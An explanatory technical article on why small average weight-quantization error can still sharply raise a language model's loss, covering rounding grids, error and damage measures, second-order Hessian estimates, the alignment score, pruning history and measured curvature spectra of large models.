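# Why low average quantization error can still cause large loss increases in large language models

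## What is quantization error, and how are its size and its damage measured?

Quantization reduces the memory that a neural network needs by storing its numbers at lower precision. A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers usually store its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, in 16 bits each. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy also generates text faster, because speed is limited mainly by how quickly weights can be moved from memory to the processor (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*). In *HeRo-Q*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 48.5 tokens per second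 for the 16-bit version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and 115.2 for a 4-bit copy on the same type of chip.

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a trained model without retraining it. This changes each weight slightly, and the quantization error, written e, is the list of these changes, quantized weight minus original weight. In the notation W4A16, the weights have 4 bits and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from its input, have 16 bits. W3A16 means the same with 3-bit weights.

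### Grids, steps and groups

Most weights sit in matrices. A layer of the model multiplies its list of input numbers by a weight matrix, so that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so rounding has to move every weight to one of at most 16 grid points. The simplest grid is evenly spaced and symmetric about zero. von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization*, write it as the integers from −M to M multiplied by a step size s, where M = 2^(B−1) − 1 for B bits. Four bits give M = 7 and 15 grid points, three bits give M = 3 and only 7. A common choice of step, also known as the scale, is the largest absolute weight divided by M, which makes the grid just wide enough to cover everything. Round-to-nearest, the simplest quantizer, then moves each weight w to the closest grid value:

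q = s × round(w / s)

Papers define the quantization grid differently. *GyRot* (2026) uses 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) divides the largest weight by 2^B − 1 to get the step size, which means dividing by 15 at four bits, whereas von Berg and colleagues divide by 7. Step sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the grid each paper uses.

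One step can apply to a whole matrix, one output channel (a row of the matrix), or a small group of neighbouring weights within a channel. *OffQ* (2026) calls these per-tensor, per-channel and per-group quantization. Smaller groups fit the weights more closely but need more stored scales. Groups of 128 are typical, and recent methods go down to 32, 16 or 8. The overhead is modest for groups of 128. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) counts 4.16 bits per weight for a 4-bit grid with groups of this size, which matches storing a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset per group.

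The offset, or zero-point, shifts the grid so that it need not be symmetric about zero. If the weights lie between −0.8 and 1.2, a symmetric grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, even though no weights lie below −0.8. Its step is therefore 1.2 times as large as that of a shifted grid with the same number of points. Grids can also be unevenly spaced. NVFP4, a 4-bit format with one scale per 16 weights, uses the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

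### Eight weights and an outlier

In a group of eight weights whose largest magnitude is 0.070, a symmetric 4-bit grid has a step of 0.070 / 7 = 0.010. A weight of −0.043 is −4.3 steps, so it rounds to −4 steps, or −0.040, with an error of +0.003. If an outlier of 0.420 replaces the first weight and the other seven stay the same, the step grows to 0.060. The same −0.043 weight is now −0.72 steps, so it rounds to −1 step, or −0.060, with an error of −0.017.

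| Original weight | Rounded, step 0.010 | Error | Rounded, step 0.060 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 (then 0.420) | 0.070 | 0 | 0.420 | 0 |
| −0.043 | −0.040 | +0.003 | −0.060 | −0.017 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | −0.002 | 0 | −0.012 |
| −0.028 | −0.030 | −0.002 | 0 | +0.028 |
| 0.051 | 0.050 | −0.001 | 0.060 | +0.009 |
| −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.004 | 0 | +0.006 |
| 0.034 | 0.030 | −0.004 | 0.060 | +0.026 |
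| −0.017 | −0.020 | −0.003 | 0 | +0.017 |

Quantization preserves the outlier itself, but four of the other seven values round to zero, and the mean squared error of the seven rises from 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 39. This is the main reason for using small groups, which confine an outlier's effect to its few neighbours.

### Why the error variance is about step²/12

A weight inside the grid's range is at most half a step from the nearest grid point, so its error lies between −s/2 and s/2. If every error in that interval is equally likely, the errors have mean zero and density 1/s, and their variance is the integral of x²/s from −s/2 to s/2, which is (1/s) × 2(s/2)³/3 = s²/12. For the group above, the formula gives 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ before the outlier is introduced and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ after. These are close to the values worked out by hand, though with seven weights the close match is partly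 luck. Because the variance grows with the square of the step, the symmetric grid, whose step is 1.2 times larger, has 44% more variance.

The assumption behind the formula goes back to Bennett in 1948. Helcig and colleagues use a form of it that requires the density of the weights to be nearly constant across each interval between rounding boundaries. *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) relies on a related condition from Widrow, which in effect requires that the distribution have no structure much finer than the step. This assumption is usually safe with 256 grid points but less safe with 15 or 7, because most weights are close to zero and a single interval can contain the distribution's whole peak.

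The formula fails outright if the outlier in the example is increased to 1.400. The step is then 0.200 and all seven ordinary weights round to zero, so each error is the weight with its sign reversed. The mean squared error of the seven is 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, while s²/12 gives 3.3 × 10⁻³, more than three times the actual value. The error also no longer behaves like random noise, because it always points from the weight towards zero.

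A quantizer can also use a smaller step and clip the largest weights, moving those that fall outside the grid to its edge. *QWHA* (2025) notes that most errors then still lie within half a step, but the errors on clipped weights can be extremely large. Choosing the step therefore means trading rounding error against clipping error. In tests by von Berg and colleagues on five language models, the rule for choosing the step mattered a great deal at 2 and 3 bits but hardly at all from 6 bits up.

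### Measures of size

The mean squared error is the squared length of e divided by the number of weights. It depends on the scale of the weights, so researchers often report the relative weight error instead, which is the length of e divided by the length of the original weight vector. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the original and quantized weights and equals 1 when they point the same way. The eight-weight group without its outlier has a relative error of 7.1% and a cosine similarity of 0.998.

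Trained models give similar figures. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded six models from the Qwen3, Pythia and OLMo3 families to NVFP4 and found relative errors of 9.47% to 9.50% and cosine similarities of about 0.9955. The two measures carry nearly the same information here, because for vectors of equal length the squared relative error is twice the difference between 1 and the cosine, and 2 × 0.0045 is about 9.5% squared. Randomly initialized copies of the same models had a relative error of 9.51%. This kind of relative weight error depends largely on the grid and the overall shape of the weight distribution, and it carries almost no information about what the model does with its weights.

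Such averages can also look good when most of the weights are lost. In the group with the outlier of 1.400, seven of the eight weights are rounded to zero, yet the relative error is 5.9% and the cosine similarity is 0.998. Both are slightly better than in the harmless case because the one nonzero weight makes up nearly all of the vector's length.

Layer output error is the squared difference between a layer's outputs before and after quantization on the same inputs, ‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖², where the rows of X are the inputs, W is the original weight matrix and Ŵ is the quantized one. Computing it requires calibration data, a small sample of text to run through the model. Errors count more in weights that multiply large inputs than in weights whose inputs are always close to zero. When the inputs are uncorrelated and all equally large, layer output error is proportional to the mean squared error of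 the weights.

Layer output error is closer to what the model computes, but it still doesn't measure the effect on later layers. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* (Xu, Sharify and colleagues, 2024) compared round-to-nearest with GPTQ, a method that adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the error from those already rounded. On GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, GPTQ always gave a lower layer output error, which it is designed to do, but in some cases the whole model had a higher loss. The paper used one scale per matrix, which is coarser than most practitioners would choose today, so the size of the mismatch may be different when each group of weights has its own scale.

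### Measures of damage

The loss of a language model is its cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

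The loss increase is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the quantized model's perplexity to the original's. Zhang and colleagues report that the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 6.41 on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles, and 6.65 after GPTQ at 4 bits. The loss increase is ln(6.65 / 6.41) = 0.037 nats. At 3 bits the perplexity is 20.13 and the loss increase is 1.14 nats, about thirty times as much. Such figures are comparable only on the same text, since the same unquantized model has a perplexity of 12.28 on the web text of C4. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues prefer to divide the increase by the original cross-entropy because, they argue, a given rise matters more when the loss is already low. By that measure, the 4-bit model is 2% worse than the original.

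Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original model's probabilities p for every possible next token with the quantized model's probabilities q, by summing p × ln(p / q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. For Qwen3-32B in NVFP4, Chen and colleagues found a loss increase of 0.019 nats on C4 but a KL divergence of 0.045. Quantization raises the probability of the correct token at some positions and lowers it at others, so the changes partly cancel in the average cross-entropy. They don't cancel in the average KL divergence, because it is positive at every position where the probabilities differ.

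KL divergence also has practical problems. Helcig and colleagues sum only over the ten most likely tokens, so their values may differ from those computed over the full vocabulary. Very small values are also hard to compute. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, understated the mean divergence of an 8-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 19% at 16-bit precision, and returned impossible negative values for 30% of tokens. Computing the divergence directly from the model's raw scores, rather than from probabilities, fixed the problem.

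Task accuracy, the share of benchmark questions a model gets right, is the measure closest to what users care about, but it is also the least sensitive. In tests by Chen and colleagues, quantized Qwen3-32B lost an average of 0.43 percentage points across six benchmarks, and its score rose on two of them. Yet its first choice for the next token differed from the original model's at 10.7% of positions in C4. To detect changes that accuracy can hide, researchers measure flips, the percentage of multiple-choice answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates flips into drops and leapfrogs. When the two balance, accuracy stays the same no matter how many answers have changed.

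Helcig and colleagues use another measure, the expected acceptance rate, which is the probability mass that the two models' predictions share. It was 0.938 for a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One minus this rate is the total variation distance. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the flip rate is roughly equal to this distance and is related to the KL divergence by a power law.

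### Slope and curvature

How much damage an error of a given size does depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. The trained model is near the bottom of a valley, and rounding moves it a short way, by e. The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, which give how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Near the bottom of the valley the slopes are close to zero, so the damage depends on how quickly they grow as the model moves away. The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of the slopes' rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j increases.

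In a long, narrow valley, a step along the floor changes the height very little, while a step of the same length towards one of the walls raises it steeply. These two directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, which means that a step along either one changes the slope in that direction and in no other. The eigenvalue is the rate of that change. It is large across the valley (a steep direction) and near zero along the floor (a flat direction). A language model has as many such directions as it has weights, and a typical one mixes many weights, so looking at weights one at a time does not reveal it.

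The usual measures of error size do not distinguish weight changes that barely affect the loss from those that raise it steeply. Zhang and colleagues made two 3-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B whose errors differed in length by only about a fifth, but whose perplexities were 8 and 20. The question is how weight changes of similar size, both small on average, can leave one model usable and the other badly damaged.

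## How can two errors of the same size raise the loss by different amounts?

The damage from an error e can be estimated by following the loss along a straight line from the trained weights to the quantized ones. Let t run from 0 at the trained model to 1 at the quantized model. At the start of the line the loss changes at the rate gᵀe, where g is the gradient. This is each weight's slope multiplied by that weight's error, summed over all weights. The rate itself changes along the line by eᵀHe, the curvature-weighted error, which multiplies each Hessian entry by the errors of the two weights it links and adds up the results. If the curvature is the same all along the line, the slope at position t is gᵀe + t × eᵀHe. Adding up the slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the second-order estimate:

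loss increase ≈ gᵀe + ½eᵀHe

The estimate leaves out any change in curvature between the original and quantized weights. *BARQ* (2026) bounds this remainder by a constant times the cube of the error's length. Halving every weight's error therefore halves the gradient term, cuts the curvature term to a quarter and cuts this bound to an eighth. The remainder is negligible for small enough errors, but the gradient term shrinks the slowest of the three, so a small error doesn't justify ignoring the gradient term.

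### Dropping the gradient term

Most papers on quantization leave out the gradient term because training has already pushed the gradient close to zero. Wang and Yang (2024), in *Taming Sensitive Weights*, make this argument for the OPT and LLaMA language models. Leaving the term out is an approximation. *VisionMX* (2026), a paper on vision models, states, "Pretraining alone does not ensure exact stationarity". The gradient also depends on the text, so a model whose average gradient is zero on its training data can still have a nonzero gradient on WikiText-2.

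Random error gives another reason to drop the first-order term gᵀe, even when the gradient isn't zero. *Q-PACE* (Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2026) treats the errors as random with mean zero, so upward and downward contributions to gᵀe cancel on average. In any single case they don't cancel exactly, but the remainder is small. If the errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, the typical size of gᵀe is the length of g times the length of e, divided by the square root of the number of weights. For 8 billion weights that square root is about 89,000, so gᵀe is typically about 1/89,000 of what it would be if the same size of error pointed straight uphill. The argument is weaker when many weights round to zero, because their errors then all point towards zero.

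Neither argument applies once quantization has moved a model away from its trained weights. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) argues that when a method adjusts the remaining weights as it quantizes, deviations build up and make the gradient matter again. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Align, Then Correct*, measured a related effect in a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-4B. They first added small correction matrices chosen to minimize the second-order term, then used the remaining gradient to compute a further correction. This second correction was larger than the first in every layer, and more than ten times as large in most layers. They computed the gradient on the quantized model, so the result doesn't show that g was large at the original weights. The estimate below starts from the original weights and keeps only ½eᵀHe. A later section considers whether that is accurate enough at 2 or 3 bits.

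### Splitting the error by direction

An example from Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, needs only two weights. Their Hessian has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.5 in both off-diagonal entries, so that

eᵀHe = e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂

If both errors are +0.1, this comes to 0.03 and the estimated loss increase is 0.015. If one error is +0.1 and the other is −0.1, it comes to 0.01 and the estimated increase is 0.005. The first increase is three times the second, even though each weight moves by the same amount in both cases. The loss rises more steeply when the weights move together (eigenvalue 1.5) than when they move in opposite directions (eigenvalue 0.5).

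The same split works for any number of weights. With d weights, the Hessian has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any error is a sum of steps along them. Call the length of the step along the i-th eigenvector cᵢ and the eigenvalue λᵢ. The squared length of the whole error is then c₁² + c₂² + … + c_d², by Pythagoras. A step along one eigenvector changes the slope only in that direction, so the products of different steps drop out of eᵀHe, which leaves

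½eᵀHe = ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_d c_d²)

Mean squared error weights every cᵢ² equally, but the change in loss weights each one by its eigenvalue, so two errors of the same size can change the loss by different amounts unless all the eigenvalues are equal. At an exact minimum, no eigenvalue is negative, so no small error can lower the loss. A trained model is rarely at an exact minimum, and some of its eigenvalues may be slightly negative.

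### Random, steep and flat errors

Suppose first that the error has no preferred direction. Each eigenvector then receives, on average, an equal share of the squared length, ‖e‖²/d. The expected loss increase is half the squared length times the average eigenvalue. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries, so

expected increase = ½ × ‖e‖² × trace(H) / d

Wang and Yang model round-to-nearest error as independent noise with variance step²/12. When every weight has the same step, the expected loss increase is therefore step²/24 times the trace.

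The loss increases most when the whole error e lies along the steepest eigenvector. The increase is then ½λmax‖e‖², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues derive this as the upper bound for any error of that length. An error of the same length confined to flat directions barely raises the loss, because the eigenvalues in those directions are close to zero.

The random case is useful because the trace can be estimated without writing down the Hessian. A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. Volkova and colleagues instead add random noise to one layer at a time, measure how much the loss rises, and fit that rise against the mean squared size of the noise. The fitted slope estimates half the trace for that layer and requires only forward passes through the model. This is a variant of Hutchinson's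 method, a standard way to estimate traces. *HAWQ-V2* (2019) had already used the average trace to decide which parts of an image model should get more bits.

Volkova and colleagues used their estimates to assign precision to layers while training language models. In a model with 500 million weights, the correlation between predicted damage and final test loss was 0.98 across several precision assignments. Those models could adapt to the rounding during training, so this is only indirect evidence about rounding a model after training. It still suggests that each layer's average curvature provides much of the information needed to compare whole layers.

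### The alignment score

To separate the direction of an error from its size, Zhang and colleagues divide the curvature-weighted error by the largest value it could have for an error of that length:

alignment score = eᵀHe / (‖e‖² × λmax)

The score is 1 when all the error lies in the steepest direction and close to 0 when it lies in flat ones. The estimated loss increase is half the product of the score, the largest eigenvalue and the squared length of the error. For a random error, the expected score is trace(H)/(d × λmax), the average eigenvalue divided by the largest. Quantization error is unusually well or badly aligned only if its score differs from this chance value. If the chance value is 0.001, even a score of 0.05 means the estimated loss increase is fifty times the average for random errors of the same length.

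In a made-up model with 1,000 directions, one direction has an eigenvalue of 1,000 and the other 999 each have an eigenvalue of 0.1. The trace is 1,099.9, the average eigenvalue is about 1.1, and the chance value of the alignment score is 0.0011.

| Where the error lies | Squared length | Loss increase (nats) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random (expected value) | 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.0011 |
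| A tenth of the squared length in the steep direction | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| None in the steep direction | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| All in the steep direction | 0.01 | 5.0 | 1 |
| A tenth in the steep direction, smaller error | 0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The first four errors have the same length, but they raise the loss by amounts ranging from 0.0005 to 5 nats. (In a real model, an increase of 5 nats would be far too large for the estimate to be reliable.) The last error has only a quarter of the squared length of the others, so it would rank as the best of the five by any measure of average size, but it raises the loss about 23 times as much as the random error.

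Most of the loss increase from random error also comes from the steep direction. On average only a thousandth of the error's squared length falls there, but it is multiplied by 1,000 and contributes 0.005 of the 0.0055 nats. The other 999 directions together contribute 0.0005. A quantizer that kept its error out of the steep direction would therefore raise the loss by about one-eleventh as much as one with random error of the same size. When curvature is very uneven, two methods can differ this much even if neither has an error that is unusually aligned with the steep direction. The next section reports how uneven curvature is in real models.

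Random errors of the same size can also raise the loss by different amounts. When one direction is much steeper than the rest, the increase depends mostly on how much of the error lies along it. In the example, about one random error in nine raises the loss by less than 0.0006 nats, and about one in twenty raises it by more than 0.019. If many directions were similarly steep, these differences would average out, and random errors of the same size would raise the loss by nearly the same amount.

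### From deleting weights to rounding them

The second-order estimate entered the field through pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. Deleting a weight of value u is the same as giving it an error of −u. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla set out to replace the common assumption that the smallest weights are the least important. Their handwritten-digit network had only 2,578 adjustable weights, but its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute at the time, so they kept only the diagonal. The predicted increase in loss from deleting a weight was then ½hu², where h is that weight's diagonal entry. Deleting a small weight with a large h can therefore raise the loss more than deleting a large weight with a small h.

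Deleting weights in this order raised the training error much less than deleting the smallest first. The predicted total increase agreed well with the actual increase until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone, and then the two diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to the neglected interactions between weights, which added up, and to the deletion of larger weights, which moved the network too far for a quadratic estimate to be accurate.

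Three years later, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* restored the interactions between weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to offset each deletion. With the two-weight Hessian above, deleting a first weight of 0.1 and leaving the second alone raises the loss by 0.005. Raising the second weight by 0.05 at the same time reduces that increase by a quarter, to 0.00375, even though the squared length of the error grows by a quarter. GPTQ applies the same kind of compensation to rounding.

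Hassibi and Stork found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they tried. In a nine-weight network trained on the exclusive-or function, deleting the smallest weight, Optimal Brain Damage and their own method each removed a different weight. Only the network pruned by their method could still solve the problem, and retraining could not fix the other two. They pointed out that deleting the smallest weights amounts to assuming equal curvature in every direction. Judging a quantizer by its mean squared error makes the same assumption.

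*Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) applied the pruning estimate to quantization by multiplying each weight's squared rounding error by that weight's diagonal Hessian entry. This version can identify sensitive weights, but it ignores the signs of the errors. It therefore gives the same estimate for both cases in the two-weight example, where the loss differed only because of the signs.

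Nagel and colleagues tested whether the signs of the rounding errors matter in ResNet18, an image classifier. They rounded only its first layer to 4 bits. They tried round-to-nearest and 100 random roundings, in which each weight goes up or down with a probability that depends on how close it is to each grid point. The full-precision network classified 69.68% of the test images correctly.

| Rounding of the first layer | Accuracy |
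|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 52.29% |
| 100 random roundings, mean and standard deviation | 52.06% ± 5.52 |
| Best of the 100 | 63.06% |
| All weights up, or all weights down | 0.10% |

Of the 100 random roundings, 48 gave higher accuracy than round-to-nearest. None of them can have had a smaller weight error, since round-to-nearest minimizes the error of every weight separately, and their error was typically much larger. A calculation in *QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) implies that random rounding has twice the mean squared error of round-to-nearest when weights are spread evenly between grid points. One would expect the wide spread in accuracy if errors in a few directions caused most of the damage. Nagel and colleagues computed eᵀHe for each of the 100 roundings and found that it clearly correlated with accuracy.

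Rounding every weight up gives about four times the mean squared error of round-to-nearest, and only about twice that of random rounding, yet it reduced an image classifier's accuracy to chance on 1,000 classes. This is probably because all the errors have the same sign. For two weights that feed the same output, the off-diagonal Hessian entry depends on the product of their inputs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so this product is usually positive and errors of the same sign reinforce each other.

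Choosing the roundings to minimize eᵀHe raised the accuracy to 68.62%, but this was feasible only for a single layer. To treat the whole network, Nagel and colleagues simplified the Hessian by assuming that changes to different outputs of a layer do not interact in the loss, and that the curvature with respect to each output is the same for every input. Under these assumptions, minimizing the curvature-weighted error amounts to minimizing the layer output error. The curvature of this error comes from XᵀX, the layer-input Hessian, which can be computed from the layer's inputs alone, without derivatives of the loss.

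The simplification did not lower accuracy when tested on the first layer, where it gave 69.39%. With all layers at 4 bits, round-to-nearest scored 23.99% and the finished method, AdaRound, scored 68.60%. The mismatch that Xu and colleagues found between layer output error and loss suggests that the assumptions are less safe for language models.

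## How uneven is the curvature of a language model's loss?

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers study it by multiplying it by vectors instead. The product Hv gives the rate at which each weight's slope changes as the model moves in the direction v. It can be estimated from the gradients at two points close to the trained weights w:

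Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)) / 2ε

Automatic differentiation can also compute the product without this approximation, by differentiating gᵀv, a method Pearlmutter published in 1994. The two-point version depends on the step ε, and a badly chosen step can hide the unevenness altogether. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied this version to Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found a few isolated large eigenvalues with ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With ε at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) looked like that of a random matrix.

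### From products to eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. The two-weight Hessian from the previous section has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the vector v = (1, 0) is an equal mix of its two eigenvectors. Starting from v, each multiplication scales the component along the steeper eigenvector by 1.5 and halves the other, so the ratio between them triples. The curvature along v, which is vᵀHv divided by the squared length of v, goes from 1 to 1.40 to 1.49 and approaches 1.5. If the eigenvalue of largest magnitude is negative, power iteration finds that one instead.

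Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. In the two-weight case, (1, 1) gives 3 and (1, −1) gives 1, and their average is 2, the sum of the diagonal entries. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses both methods on trained language models. Together, the two methods give the alignment score expected by chance.

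Lanczos methods estimate the whole spectrum. They start from a random vector, multiply it by H, subtract the components along earlier vectors, and repeat. After m steps, this yields a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. Each one represents a group of eigenvalues of H and has a weight that estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues in that group.

With more steps, the method can resolve smaller eigenvalues. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, according to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Ten steps reach 1% of the largest eigenvalue, and 1,200 steps reach about a millionth. Running more steps is difficult because rounding errors accumulate, and eigenvalues the method has already found reappear as "ghosts". Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several ghosts within 25 steps on a model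 with 1.5 billion weights, and often stopped at 10 steps on very large models. Meterez and colleagues avoided ghosts by storing all 1,200 vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes for a model with only 168 million weights.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates the Hessian's top eigenvalue in large models by perturbing the weights, without any Hessian calculations. On Pythia-14M, where the true eigenvalue can be computed, the estimate followed it closely throughout training.

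### Substitutes for the Hessian

Quantization methods need a curvature matrix for every layer that is small enough to store and often to invert, so they use approximations. One is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the model's raw scores for the next token as linear functions of the weights. It keeps the curvature of the cross-entropy and leaves out the curvature of the network, so it never has negative eigenvalues.

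For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for a token drawn from the model's predictions. The empirical Fisher matrix instead uses the token that actually came next in the text. It needs only ordinary gradients, but it differs from the true Fisher matrix when the model's predictions differ from the real distribution of text.

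Both matrices are still as large as the Hessian. The Kronecker-factored form splits the curvature of one layer into an input-side matrix A, which averages the products of pairs of inputs, and an output-side matrix B, which averages the products of pairs of gradients with respect to the layer's outputs. The entry linking the weight in row i, column j to the weight in row k, column l is then

H(ij, kl) ≈ B(i, k) × A(j, l)

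For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this approximation takes 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. But it assumes that large inputs and large gradients occur independently of each other across tokens, and that weights in different layers do not interact.

The layer-input Hessian XᵀX keeps only the input side and replaces B with the identity matrix, so an error in one output counts as much as the same error in any other. GPTQ makes this simplification, and so, according to Song and colleagues, do several methods for repairing quantized models. It can hide much of the unevenness, because each eigenvalue of the Kronecker-factored form is the product of one eigenvalue from each side. If the input eigenvalues vary by a factor of 1,000 and the output eigenvalues by a factor of 100, the layer's curvature varies by a factor of 100,000, but XᵀX shows only the factor of 1,000. The simplification also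 repeats every eigenvalue of XᵀX once per output, so this layer would have 4,096 equally steep directions for each one.

Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption that layers do not interact, using a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. They measured how one layer's gradient changed when they moved all the model's weights in a random direction, and again when they moved only that layer's weights by the same amounts. If layers did not interact, the two changes would be equal. On average over 28 layers, the difference between the two changes was 94% as long as the change from moving all the weights, and the cosine between the two changes was 0.31.

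Granziol and Juarev conclude that the layer-by-layer approximation can "fail catastrophically". A milder reading is also possible. A cosine of 0.31 implies that a layer's own weights account for roughly a tenth of the squared change in its gradient, which leaves an average of about 3% for each of the other 27 layers. A layer therefore affects its own gradient more than a typical other layer does, but less than the other layers do combined. In a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model, the average difference was 121% and the cosine was close to zero. Exact products with a random vector should not give an average difference much above 100%, so numerical noise may have contributed to that result.

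Other researchers describe the Hessian as nearly block-diagonal, meaning its large entries link weights within the same small block. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the large number of classes a model predicts, which for a language model are the tokens in its vocabulary. In *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a block can be as small as one row of a weight matrix. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) computed the exact Hessian for a small subset of a model's weights and found it approximately diagonal. These findings are compatible with strong interactions between layers, because billions of small entries can have a larger combined effect than a few large ones.

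When rounding errors are random, the interactions between layers cancel on average, because errors in two layers are as likely to reinforce each other as to offset each other. The interactions matter when the errors in different layers are correlated.

### Measured spectra

Early measurements on neural networks found a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) proposed a more regular pattern, in which the eigenvalue at rank i is proportional to i raised to a fixed negative power. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, reported such a power law in both image networks and language models. According to Granziol and Juarev, the models in that work had 100 million to 1 billion weights. Tang and colleagues also found that the shape of a language model's spectrum predicted how well it generalized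 during training, while conventional measures of sharpness were nearly useless. This result concerns generalization rather than rounding, but it is a reason not to judge a model by its largest eigenvalue alone.

Meterez and colleagues measured the most detailed spectrum, on a transformer they trained with 150 million weights, plus 18 million for reading and predicting tokens. They used 1,200 Lanczos steps to resolve eigenvalues across six orders of magnitude. In the tail of the spectrum, the eigenvalues fell with rank i as i^−0.65 for the Hessian and i^−0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix. Between rank 100,000 and rank 10 million, they therefore fell by a factor of 20 for the Hessian and 83 for the Gauss–Newton matrix. The researchers multiplied each layer's curvature by a factor from their training recipe, so the balance between layers is not exactly that of the plain Hessian.

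*WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of LLaMA-3-1B's loss before and during training at low precision. In the original 16-bit model, the transformer layers had a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at an exact minimum. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, had no negative eigenvalues.

Measurements of much larger models are cruder. The table lists the main results, with one measurement of a substitute for comparison.

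| Measured by | Model | Lanczos steps | Matrix | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | Transformer, 168 million weights | 1,200 | Hessian of the loss | Tail falls as i^−0.65 |
| Meterez and colleagues | Same | 1,200 | Gauss–Newton | Tail falls as i^−0.96 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-3-1B | 100, from 200 random starts | Hessian of the loss | Positive and negative eigenvalues in the transformer layers |
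| Granziol | Llama 70B, distilled by DeepSeek | 10 | Hessian of the loss | Eigenvalues from about −82,000 to 21,000, almost all near zero |
| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI's open model, 120 billion weights | 10 | Hessian of the loss | Very large negative eigenvalues |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Not applicable | Layer-input Hessian | A few directions dominate |

In Granziol's run on WikiText, the eigenvalue estimates away from zero had a combined weight of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a model with 70 billion weights, that is about 50 directions, though one random starting vector gives only a rough count. Granziol calls the large negative eigenvalues strange because they mean the loss would fall steeply along some directions even though the model has finished training. The text used for the measurement may be part of the reason, since in Pythia-12B the negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger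 sample of its training text but remained on a sample of Wikipedia.

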